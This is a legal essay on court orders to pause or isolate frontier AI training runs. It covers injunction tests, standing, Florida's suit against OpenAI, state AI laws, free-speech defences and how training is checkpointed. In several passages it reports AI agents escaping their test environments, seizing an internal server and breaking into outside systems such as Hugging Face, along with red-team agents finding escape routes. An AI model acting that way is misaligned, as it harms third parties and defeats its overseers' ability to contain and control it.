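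When a lawsuit is about something dangerous, a judge can easily confuse P, the applicant's chance of winning, with q, the chance of an accident, and the mistake can reverse the result. Suppose the applicant has a 90% chance of winning and the chance of an accident is 0.1%. The left side of the formula is 0.9 × 0.1% × $10 billion, or $9 million, and the right side is 0.1 × $14.4 million, or $1.44 million, so the judge should order the pause. If she used 0.1% as P and left out q, she would compare $10 million with about $14.4 million and refuse. The same mistake can also lead her to grant an order she should refuse. An applicant with a 2% chance of winning and a 1% chance of an accident should lose, because $2 million is less than $14.1 million. If the judge used 1% as P and left out q, she would compare $100 million with about $14.3 million and stop a run that is probably lawful. If an applicant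 has no legal claim at all, P is zero and the formula never supports an order, however dangerous the run.

The example assumes that the pause reduces the risk, for instance by giving evaluators time to examine the latest checkpoint. If the developer resumes after three days and has the same accident on the fourth, q is zero. The formula also counts only irreparable harm. Chip rental can be repaid, so a bond that covered it would reduce the harm counted on the developer's side. The result depends heavily on the assumed $10 billion loss. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the judge needs a probability above 1.4% to order the cheapest pause at even odds. If it is $1 trillion, she needs only about 1 in 69,000.

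### Why a judge following Winter could still refuse

Suppose the pause costs $14.4 million, P is 0.5 and the accident has a 1% probability. The left side of Posner's formula is $50 million and the right side is $7.2 million, so the judge should grant the order. Under Winter she could refuse, because a harm with a 1% probability is not likely.

The justices did not put a number on "likely". If a judge took it to mean more probable than not, she would have to refuse to order a pause when the chance of a $10 billion accident was 40%, even though the expected loss would be $4 billion and the pause would cost $14.4 million. She might also refuse on the separate ground that an applicant with an even chance of winning was not likely to succeed.

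There are good reasons for a strict rule. Almost any large project could cause a disaster, so a rule that let judges stop whatever might go terribly wrong would let them stop power stations and vaccine laboratories. The formula is especially easy to abuse when the claimed loss is enormous, because the applicant then needs to show only a tiny probability, and nobody can reliably tell 1 in 69,000 from 1 in a million. A rival developer could claim a trillion-dollar loss as easily as a worried scientist could. An order before trial also restrains a company that no court has found to have broken the law, often on evidence from only one side.

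But under Winter, the size of a disaster doesn't matter until the applicant has shown that it will probably happen. That does little damage when the harms on each side are of similar size, as they often are in disputes between companies. It makes less sense when one harm is 700 times the other. The rule is a sensible protection against alarmist applicants, but it deals poorly with rare catastrophes.

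Applicants can sometimes avoid the problem by relying on a smaller and more certain harm. In July, Hugging Face did not need to predict a catastrophe, because an intrusion in progress makes further harm likely under any definition of the word. An isolation order in such a case fits the Winter test well, but a pause order against a training run that might produce a dangerous model fits badly unless the applicant can point to something that has already gone wrong.

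### What waiting costs the applicant

An applicant can lose on timing alone, as xAI did when it challenged Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images. The state enacted the ban on 7 May 2026, and xAI asked for a TRO 83 days later, three days before the ban took effect. Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, refused the request in a two-page order because of that delay. He had asked both sides to agree on how to keep matters as they were until he could hear the case on the normal schedule. They could not agree, so he set a hearing for 19 August.

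He relied on the delay again when he refused a preliminary injunction. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the winning side, quotes his view that xAI's slowness "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state, whose legislators had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. xAI had argued that the ban restricts free speech and would catch even harmless pictures of shirtless men, according to Gizmodo. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. An applicant who cannot show irreparable harm can therefore lose before the judge decides who is right.

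MPR News (2026) reports that xAI has given notice of an appeal to the Eighth Circuit, which has been strict about delay. In February 2026 that court upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for one (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). xAI can argue that it waited less than three months.

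Delay could easily hurt an AI applicant too. If the OpenAI employee imagined earlier had gone to court on 5 July, she would have had to explain why she had not applied after an agent used the internet without permission on 26 May, 40 days before. She could answer that each warning sign was more serious than the last. An outside evaluator who wants to stop a training run should go to court when she learns about the danger, and her affidavit should give that date. If the developer announces in March that the run will start in June, an application on the last day of May would look much like xAI's.

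Delay can weaken an application, but the specific facts that Rule 65 demands take time to collect. A judge should be careful about what she infers from delay. xAI said it feared harm to itself, so its slowness was evidence of how much it feared that harm. A regulator that takes two months to act on a dangerous model may only be understaffed, and the public is in no less danger. Posner's formula has no term for delay, so delay should count only as far as it changes the judge's estimate of the harm.

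### Can a judge estimate the odds?

Judge Swygert thought the formula was useless because nobody could put numbers into it. He objected that the majority had never said how to measure P, Hp or Hd, and he predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". Posner had already conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the factors. He called the formula an aid to analysis rather than a new legal standard, and he described the distributor's likely loss only as "substantial".

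The objection is a good one against a judge who claims to know that the chance of an accident is 0.3%, but it is weaker against a judge who uses the formula to find out which disagreements matter. Suppose the applicant's expert puts the chance of an accident at 20% and the developer's expert puts it at 0.5%. If P is 0.5 and the pause costs $14.4 million, the judge doesn't need to choose between them, because both figures are above the 0.14% threshold. If the pause costs $500 million instead, the threshold is 5%, the experts are on opposite sides of it, and she has to decide which is more believable. She could also shorten the pause, which would save $4.8 million in idle chips for each day removed.

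Judges can estimate a risk best when something similar has happened before. The Navy could point to 40 years of sonar training. Nobody has such a record for the most capable AI models, but a particular test may have a short one. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, its staff already knew that agents had seized an internal server. A judge who knew this could have put the chance of another escape well above 0.14% without a theory about advanced AI. The hard part would have been deciding how much OpenAI's repairs had reduced that chance.

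The estimates will be least accurate when the judge hears only from the applicant, who may know little about the harm a pause would cause. The judge should then assume that the harm would be greater than the applicant says.

### Writing a different test into a statute

Congress can give judges a different test for AI emergencies, but it must say so plainly. Oyez's *Starbucks Corporation v. McKinney* recounts that Starbucks fired seven employees in Memphis in February 2022, during a campaign to form a union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides such disputes, can take years to rule, so its governing statute lets it ask a judge in the meantime for any injunction the judge finds "just and proper". The trial judge applied the local appeals court's lenient test and ordered Starbucks to reinstate the employees. Under that test, the agency needed only "reasonable cause"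 to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, which meant a legal theory that was substantial and not frivolous.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2024. Judges must apply the four factors from Winter unless there is "a clear command from Congress" (official summary, quoted in ConstitutionUS's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*), and "just and proper" is not such a command. Other statutes do change the test, by raising the applicant's burden or specifying how much weight judges must give a factor (Skadden, 2024). The majority also refused to defer to the agency's preliminary view of the case, which it regarded as one side's argument in a lawsuit.

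Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed about deference. She pointed out that the agency had received nearly 20,000 charges in 2023 and asked for an injunction in only 14 cases, so it had already done most of the screening. A Harvard Law Review note, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024), argues that judges can still defer to an administrative law judge, a neutral official inside the agency, who has already ruled on the charges. But in 2021 the average time from the complaint to that official's decision or a settlement was 286 days, which is much too long for an AI emergency.

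An AI statute that let a regulator ask a court for "appropriate relief" would therefore leave Winter in place, and the court would give the regulator's engineers no special deference. The choice of test might matter less in practice than it seems to. The same note cites research showing that judges denied about half of the labour agency's requests under the lenient test and about 30% under the four factors. But the agency may have brought stronger cases where it expected a harder test, so the choice of test could still matter.

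Legislators could instead require an order whenever the applicant shows "imminent danger", a standard American mine inspectors already use to clear a mine. This would move the weighing of harms from the judge to the legislature, which has more time and can consult more experts. But the phrase sets no minimum probability for the accident. "Imminent" mostly describes timing, and a 1% chance of disaster tonight may be less serious than a 90% chance next month.

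A list of events would be easier to apply. The statute could require a 72-hour pause if a model has copied its own weights to an outside computer, or if agents have gained administrator control of a machine outside their test environment. A judge can determine whether either happened without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. On 6 July, OpenAI's assurances might have persuaded a judge applying Winter, but the agents' control of the server would have triggered the pause automatically. The list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, and it would stop some runs that the developer had already made safe, though a needless 72-hour pause would usually do little harm. For longer pauses, or for dangers not on the list, the legislature could keep the four factors but tell judges to weigh the size of the harm against its probability. A judge would need that clear command before departing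 from Winter.

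## The legal claim an order needs

A judge who believes a training run is dangerous can't pause it unless the applicant has a cause of action, meaning a legal wrong for which the law lets the applicant sue. The temporary order must also provide the same kind of relief that the applicant could win at the end of the case. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out an order that stopped diamond companies from moving their property out of the country during a competition case, because the final judgment could only have restricted the companies' conduct and would not have dealt with that property.

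Two recent cases against OpenAI show what a strong claim looks like. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company that won the TRO against OpenAI's "Cameo" feature owned a trademark and later won a preliminary injunction. In the other case, Apple claimed that former employees had taken its trade secrets to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge said at a hearing on 14 October 2026 that he was "highly likely" to side with Apple, and that OpenAI promised not to use the material while the case continues. Both applicants owned something that the law protects, but nobody has a comparable right to have someone else's model trained safely.

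The applicant also needs standing, which in federal court means an injury of her own that the defendant caused and that the order would prevent. A past injury is not enough for an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could sue for damages, but he could not get an order against chokeholds because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would have had a similar problem once the attack was over.

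People who fear a catastrophe that would affect everyone are in an even weaker position. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* mentions a lawsuit in which nonprofit groups claim that Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. In federal court, the groups would have to show how the danger to them differs from the danger to everyone else. State courts can be strict too. In a March 2026 order (Vermont Judiciary, 2026), a judge denied ex parte relief to a man who lacked standing to bring claims on behalf of other entities.

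A state attorney general avoids much of this difficulty, because state law usually lets her sue on the public's behalf. She can also investigate before suing. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the attack on Hugging Face, and the subpoena could produce the internal records that an outsider's affidavit lacks.

### Florida v. OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has made the most ambitious attempt to use existing law. He sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026, after his office reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law, and one on public nuisance. The other five, which include negligence and defective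 design, seek only damages.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Florida's rules use that term whether or not the judge hears the other side first. According to Tom's Hardware, the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, and to stop providing ChatGPT to minors in Florida. OpenAI could not collect data from children under 13 without notice and consent, or call ChatGPT safe, accurate or reliable. It would also have to stop giving the chatbot false human attributes and using it to prolong conversations. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, citing Bloomberg Law, describes the first request as a requirement for prior authorisation of new models.

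Uthmeier's evidence includes warnings from OpenAI's own leaders. Besides the statements by Altman and a board member, he quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "broader interventions are required". "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Uthmeier's lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus and the Sirens. Uthmeier also cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on the coding service RubyGems and their attempts to hack US government websites, according to *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026).

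The warnings help Florida mainly in challenging advertising. A company that tells parents its chatbot "helps keep teens safe by default" while its leaders warn the United Nations about losing control of AI has given the state a good argument that its advertising misleads people, but the natural remedy for that is to stop the advertising. To halt training, Florida would need a claim that the training itself is unlawful.

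The complaint is weak on that point. Florida asked for permanent orders against practices that violate the consumer and nuisance laws, against collecting children's data without safeguards, and against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, but it did not ask for a halt to model development. Its allegation that OpenAI's leaders know their technology might cause human extinction is in the defective-design count, which seeks only damages. Florida filed the complaint six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it includes none of the summer's incidents.

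OpenAI could therefore argue, as the diamond companies did, that Florida is asking for more during the case than it could win at the end. De Beers binds federal courts, but a Florida judge might ask the same question. Florida's best answer is that the complaint lists "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing" among the unlawful practices and asks for an order against all of them. Florida could also amend the complaint to add the later incidents and a request about training, which would be safer.

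OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that rules should cover the whole industry. Stopping voluntarily does not usually end a lawsuit, because the defendant could start again. In Apple's case, OpenAI gave a promise that the judge can enforce. It could offer Florida the same, and a refusal would suggest that it wants to decide when the pause ends.

### Two months in the wrong court

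Florida deliberately brought no federal claims, but OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it was before Judge Aileen Cannon by 13 July, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). One of Florida's consumer claims relies on a federal children's privacy law to show that OpenAI's conduct is unfair. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that Cannon held in September that this did not give her jurisdiction. The move delayed the case by about two months. An applicant can ask a federal judge for emergency relief during such a dispute, but may have to argue about which court should hear the case before arguing about the danger.

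Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026) reports that Judge Heather Beato was reviewing the motion on 6 October. By 18 November, 51 days after Florida filed it, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed no hearing or ruling. That delay would have been serious if a dangerous run had been under way. A Florida applicant with specific facts could ask for an order without notice, but judges there are also wary of granting one. WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026) reports that in October another Highlands County judge refused to block a political advertisement ex parte and told the Republican Party to "serve the defendants and coordinate a hearing".

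Even if Florida wins, the order might not cover training. Tom's Hardware points out that Florida's consumer law provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and nothing in the complaint places a training cluster in Florida. Judges with authority over a company can sometimes order it to act outside their state, so Florida could argue for a broader order, but the wording of its own statute counts against that. An order that stopped only the release of new models to Floridians would not prevent an accident during training in another state.

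### Public nuisance and computer intrusion

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Attorneys general can sue to stop one, as can a private person who suffers a different kind of harm from everyone else. The doctrine's flexibility makes it attractive for addressing new dangers but also makes judges suspicious. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid marketing, reasoning that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product.

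That reasoning weakens a claim against ChatGPT more than it weakens a claim against a training run. A cluster whose agents keep escaping is a dangerous activity at a particular site, which nuisance law has long covered. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and remove the waste before anyone was hurt, because experts had shown a dangerous probability of serious harm. Justice Ryan, concurring, would have accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was more severe. His view would help with the rare catastrophes that the Winter test handles badly, but it is one judge's opinion in one state, and the landfill experts could rely on geology and chemistry.

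Computer-intrusion law gives victims a more definite claim. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for an injunction, typically after showing a loss of at least $5,000. Hugging Face could probably show that, since its engineers had to rebuild machines. Intent would be harder to prove, because the relevant offences require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents clearly broke in, but OpenAI's staff did not tell them to, and American courts have not settled when an agent's intent can be attributed to its operator.

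The claim would be stronger if a developer restarted the same test after learning what its agents had done. Even then, the victim's right to be left alone would be a better reason to cut the cluster off from outside networks than to stop the computation inside it.

### What the frontier-AI laws allow

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at the developers of the most capable models. These laws consist mostly of transparency rules backed by fines, so they may not be a good basis for an emergency order.

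California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The 72-hour pause in the earlier example cost $14.4 million in idle chips, so a developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than pause. The act provides for temporary injunctions only to protect employees whom a company punishes for reporting dangers. A judge can grant one on "reasonable cause", a much easier test than Winter.

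California's Unfair Competition Law may offer an indirect route to a pause. It lets the attorney general ask for an injunction against any unlawful business practice, including violations of other statutes. If a developer's published framework promises to stop training when a model escapes from its test environment, and the developer carries on anyway, the attorney general could argue that continuing violates SB 53 and ask a judge to order the company to keep its promise. The argument is untested, and it depends on what the company promised. A developer that foresaw such a lawsuit could write a vaguer framework, or amend its existing one and publish a justification.

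New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with injunctions and penalties of up to $30 million for violations. Later amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can still seek injunctions under the older section 63(12) of the Executive Law against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently. That power would work better against a developer that kept failing to report incidents than against one about to have its first serious accident.

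Illinois also has a consumer-fraud statute that lets its attorney general seek an injunction against deceptive practices. A developer that lied about its safety measures might face an order under that statute, regardless of the penalties in the newer frontier-AI law. The problem, as in Florida, is that the order would most naturally require the developer to stop lying.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, came much closer to supporting a pause order. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. The final text would have let the attorney general seek an injunction for a violation. If the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the developer could also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of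 the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Because those duties applied before training, a judge could have stopped a developer from starting or continuing a run until it complied, without deciding whether the model was dangerous. A developer that could not shut its model down would have been breaking the law. But a developer that met every requirement might still have trained something dangerous, and the bill's separate ban on unreasonable risk covered using and releasing a model, not training it.

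### The free-speech defence

A developer facing a pause order would probably argue that it is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American judges presume such orders are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The developer would say that a model is a means of producing speech, that choosing its training data and desired behaviour is an editorial decision, and that an order stopping the training blocks the model's output before any exists.

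The same defence is part of the Florida litigation over the university shooting. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports a victim's widow's reply to it. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's related arguments that a chatbot's maker is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Those suits concern what a chatbot told a user, which is closer to speech than a training run is.

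The best reply is that the order targets conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop under a nuisance law because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, because the reason for it had nothing to do with the books. Similarly, pausing a run because its agents are breaking into other companies' computers has nothing to do with what the model might write. But the bookseller could open another shop elsewhere, and OpenAI could not avoid a ban on all model development by moving to another cluster, so an order limited to one run or one cluster would be much easier to defend than Florida's request.

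Florida has also weakened this reply by combining its request to halt model development with requests to stop ChatGPT from using human-like language and prolonging conversations. Those two requests would restrict what the chatbot says, so OpenAI can cite them as evidence that the state objects to the speech. The halt is the most drastic request, but it might survive a free-speech challenge more easily than the limit on human-like language if Florida had asked for it separately.

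Requiring independent approval also poses a problem because it resembles requiring a licence to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approved films had to carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. If a court treated training as speech, an order like Florida's would need similar limits on the approving body. Without them, that body could delay a model indefinitely by never giving an answer.

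Judges have occasionally let an extreme danger outweigh the presumption. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a TRO, and then a preliminary injunction, against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would delay an article. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. A developer would argue that the case is different because hydrogen bombs already existed, whereas AI catastrophe is a forecast. An applicant could answer that the judge restrained publication, which is far closer to the core of free speech than a computation inside a data centre.

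### What a statute would have to supply

The judge in the hydrogen bomb case could apply the Atomic Energy Act, and Florida lacks a comparable statute. The act forbids certain disclosures about nuclear weapons and lets the US attorney general ask a court for a "restraining order" against anyone who has violated the act or is about to. An AI statute could copy that structure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a 2026 bill, is one attempt to write emergency powers into law.

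The most important part would be a duty that a developer can break while a model is still in training. The developer could be required to keep agents inside their test environment and, if any escape, to stop the run until it has found out how. That would be specific enough for an engineer to swear that the developer had broken it, whereas a duty to train safely would be too vague. It would also remove the need to prove intent, since the developer would be liable for an escape whether or not anyone had planned it. OpenAI would have been in breach by 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

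The statute should then say who can sue. Besides attorneys general, it should let companies whose systems an agent has entered apply, because in July the victim knew more than the attorneys general did. Giving competitors a general right to sue over safety would be a mistake, because it would give every rival a new reason to seek orders against its competitors. Musk and xAI have already asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to stop various OpenAI business activities, and the judge refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

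The law would also have to expressly authorize judges to issue pause orders and isolation orders. If an agency could issue them without a judge, the developer would have a due-process claim to a prompt hearing afterwards.

Congress would be the best legislature to create this legal claim, because a federal order could reach a cluster in any state. But a federal law that displaced state claims without providing for emergency orders would leave applicants worse off than they are now. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that an executive order of December 2025 directs the Trump administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones.

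## What counts as the status quo when a model is being trained

An applicant with a legal claim still has to tell the judge what the order should preserve until the hearing, which is traditionally the status quo. The status quo is easy to identify when someone wants to demolish a house, but a model in training keeps changing. If the judge refuses an order on Monday, the model will have had four more days of training by Friday's hearing and may have gained new capabilities. If she orders a pause, the model stays the same, but the developer has to stop the training it was already doing.

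### Three definitions

American courts usually define the status quo as the "last peaceable uncontested status existing between the parties before the dispute developed", a phrase from a standard treatise on federal procedure. Defining it as whatever state exists when the applicant files her lawsuit would be simpler and would give a clear date, but it would reward a defendant who acts quickly. If he moved his fence onto a neighbour's land the night before the neighbour sued, the judge would have to protect the new fence under that definition.

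Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, focuses instead on the remedy a court may order at the end of the case. Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, describes a "hold in place" order, which stops the parties from doing anything that would make that remedy ineffective. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, gives the examples of a defendant who sells the pet or exports the Vermeer that the lawsuit is about.

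These definitions can lead to different orders. Suppose a developer starts a training run on 1 March and nobody objects. On 10 April an outside evaluator warns that the model has become good at breaking into computers. On 20 April the developer connects the model to the internet anyway, and on 1 May a state attorney general sues. If the status quo is the last uncontested state, the judge would look to 9 April, when the run was under way without an internet connection, so she would disconnect the model and let the training continue. If it is the state on the day of filing, the model was already connected, so she would change nothing. On Bray's approach, she would ask what the final judgment might require. If it might require the developer to keep the model away from outside computers, she has to prevent any copy from reaching them before the judgment.

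### A sacramental tea and two status quos

*O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a decision of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, contains an unusually thorough argument about what counts as the status quo. A small religious group, the UDV, drank a tea called hoasca that contains DMT, a hallucinogen banned under federal drug law. After federal agents seized a shipment, the group sued under a statute protecting religious freedom. The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the ban against the group's ceremonies.

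Thirteen appeal judges reheard the case, and eight voted to uphold the injunction. But a different majority, of seven, kept a stricter test for preliminary injunctions that alter the status quo, require somebody to act, or give the applicant everything she could win at trial. For any of these, the applicant must make a strong showing both that she is likely to win and that the balance of harms favours her. A stronger showing on harm cannot make up for a weaker legal case.

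The judges disagreed about what the status quo was. Judge Michael Murphy thought it was the enforcement of the drug laws. The group had described its imports as "herbal tea" and told members to keep quiet, and he did not think anyone could create a status quo in secret. If one side deliberately conceals important facts, he wrote, the judge should look at the state of affairs when everybody knew, or should have known, those facts. Judge Stephanie Seymour saw two status quos, because the group had been practising its religion and the government had been enforcing the law once it found out. Each side disputed the other's conduct, so neither status quo was uncontested.

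Murphy's rule about secrecy would matter in an AI case because so much happens inside the company, out of public view. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had seized an internal server. Outsiders did not know about the seizure, and as far as they could tell, the agents were running in isolation. If a judge adopted that as the status quo, an order cutting the agents off from the internet would legally preserve it. However, Murphy was discussing deliberate concealment, and a company that has merely not announced an internal problem could fairly say that its case is different.

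Seymour's difficulty would also arise. The developer would say the status quo is a company training models, as it has for years, while the applicant would say it is the model without the abilities it will have next week.

### Is preserving the status quo the real purpose?

Judge Michael McConnell, who voted both to keep the stricter test and to uphold the injunction, gave the fullest defence of the tradition. He argued that a judge who does not yet know who is right should avoid forcing changes, just as a doctor should first do no harm, because if she turns out to be mistaken she has to disrupt everybody twice. He also cited research on how people value losses. In one study, duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to keep a wetland undeveloped, but those who already had the right to prevent development wanted $1,044 to give it up. So stopping a training run that is already under way may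 hurt a developer more than preventing it from starting, even if the financial loss is the same.

Murphy also argued that when an order preserves the status quo, any injury comes from the parties or from events, but when an order changes the status quo, the court itself inflicts the injury. In an AI case, this would favour letting training continue, because the judge would be responsible for a mistaken pause and the developer for a model's escape. That seems a poor guide when an escape would harm people who had no part in the lawsuit and to whom it would not matter who was at fault.

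Seymour thought that courts preserve the status quo to prevent irreparable harm, so a judge should change it when it is causing the harm, as another federal appeals court had held in 1974. But according to LAW.co's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Anthony Albence* (2026), the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware held in August 2026 that preliminary injunctions exist mainly to preserve the status quo and keep a case alive, not to prevent every irreparable harm.

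Bray's approach works better for AI. He would have the judge identify a remedy that she might need later, estimate how much irreparable harm would follow from losing it, and compare that with the irreparable harm of protecting it. Suppose the final judgment might forbid the developer to release a model. Another week of training does not take that remedy away, because the judge can forbid the release of the more capable model too. The remedy would be permanently lost if the developer published the weights, if someone stole them, or if an agent copied them to a computer nobody can find. A judge who followed this approach would usually isolate the cluster first, and would order a pause only if the training itself might lead to an escape or if isolation could not be trusted.

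Bray also stresses that the judge can learn as the case proceeds, because she can make an order last a day or a week and revisit it when she knows more. This approach works well for AI if the order produces information, for example by giving evaluators access to the latest checkpoint, but badly if the judge plans to learn by waiting to see whether the accident happens.

### Orders to act and orders to refrain

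A mandatory injunction orders someone to do something, and a prohibitory injunction orders them not to. Mandatory injunctions are harder to get before trial, partly because they usually change the status quo. Another reason, which Murphy repeated from an earlier case, is that a judge who orders someone to act may have to keep checking whether they are doing it properly. It is easier to check that a company has not released a model than that it has secured one. The Ninth Circuit also disfavours mandatory injunctions. In a 1979 case that Seymour quoted, it required the facts and the law to "clearly favor" the applicant.

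The distinction between prohibitory and mandatory orders can be hard to draw. An order to stop training is prohibitory if the judge writes "do not run any training step after 6 p.m." and looks mandatory if she writes "shut the run down", although engineers would do the same thing in either case. An appeals court quoted in *O Centro* said that the difference is often "more semantical than substantive", and another pointed out that the status quo may be a "condition of action" instead of a condition of rest. A training run is a condition of action, so it continues without an order, and an order to refrain from training would interrupt it.

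Seymour resolved this by asking what the lawsuit was basically about. The government had complained that the injunction contained 36 provisions requiring it to act. She replied that they were there because the government had insisted on some oversight of the tea, and that the order as a whole still required it to leave the group alone. Similarly, if a developer's lawyers ask for detailed rules on who may access the checkpoint and how the run may restart, they will have trouble arguing later that the detail makes the order mandatory. Sensible applicants will still ask for prohibitions where they can, and keep the required acts few and easy to check.

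### How engineers pause and resume a run

Resuming a paused run requires a checkpoint that contains more than the model's weights. The usual training methods also keep two running averages for each weight, which control how much the next step changes it. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would therefore hold about three trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each. It also records how many steps the run has completed, which training data it has already used and the state of the random-number generators.

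To pause, the engineers let the machines finish the current step, write these numbers to storage and end the job. To resume, they load the numbers onto the chips, skip the data already used and check that the model's error continues from where it left off. Developers do this routinely. Meta reported that training of its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and only 47 of those interruptions were planned. Because of tiny rounding differences, a resumed run will not produce exactly the same model as an uninterrupted one, but there is no reason to expect the model to be worse.

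Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to pause cleanly. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the system strengthens whatever earned a high score. Thousands of copies of the model may be working at once, each in its own simulated computer. A checkpoint preserves the weights but typically not every half-finished attempt, so engineers discard those attempts. They also have to make sure that the copies have stopped. Perez warns that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. This happened to OpenAI in July, when it found a checkpoint still in use four days after it thought it had stopped the model.

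### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's own pauses give some idea of how long a useful pause lasts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes several. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then examined each job before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study how the model behaved.

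The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its monitoring and restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access.

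Both pauses would fit within the 14 days of an ordinary federal TRO, but the comparison makes a TRO look more adequate than it is. The company could begin repairs at once, without arguing about whether they were necessary. The August pause also did not fix the problem, since a model reached the internet again a little over a month after OpenAI announced the new safeguards. Fourteen days may be enough time to repair a known fault but not to establish that there are no others.

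The restarts were gradual and conditional. Because the environment had changed, OpenAI did not just reload a checkpoint and continue. A judge who orders a pause should therefore expect to discuss what has to be different when it ends, as regulators did before the Boeing 737 MAX flew again. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he reviewed fully specifies what must be preserved or when operation may resume.

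OpenAI's tests also show why a pause order needs exceptions. A ban on running any AI agent would have prevented the exercise that found the flaws. A ban on all training could also be too broad. In June, Anthropic trained a classifier, a small model that screens requests, to block the weakness that had worried the government. This was one of the steps that led to its models' return.

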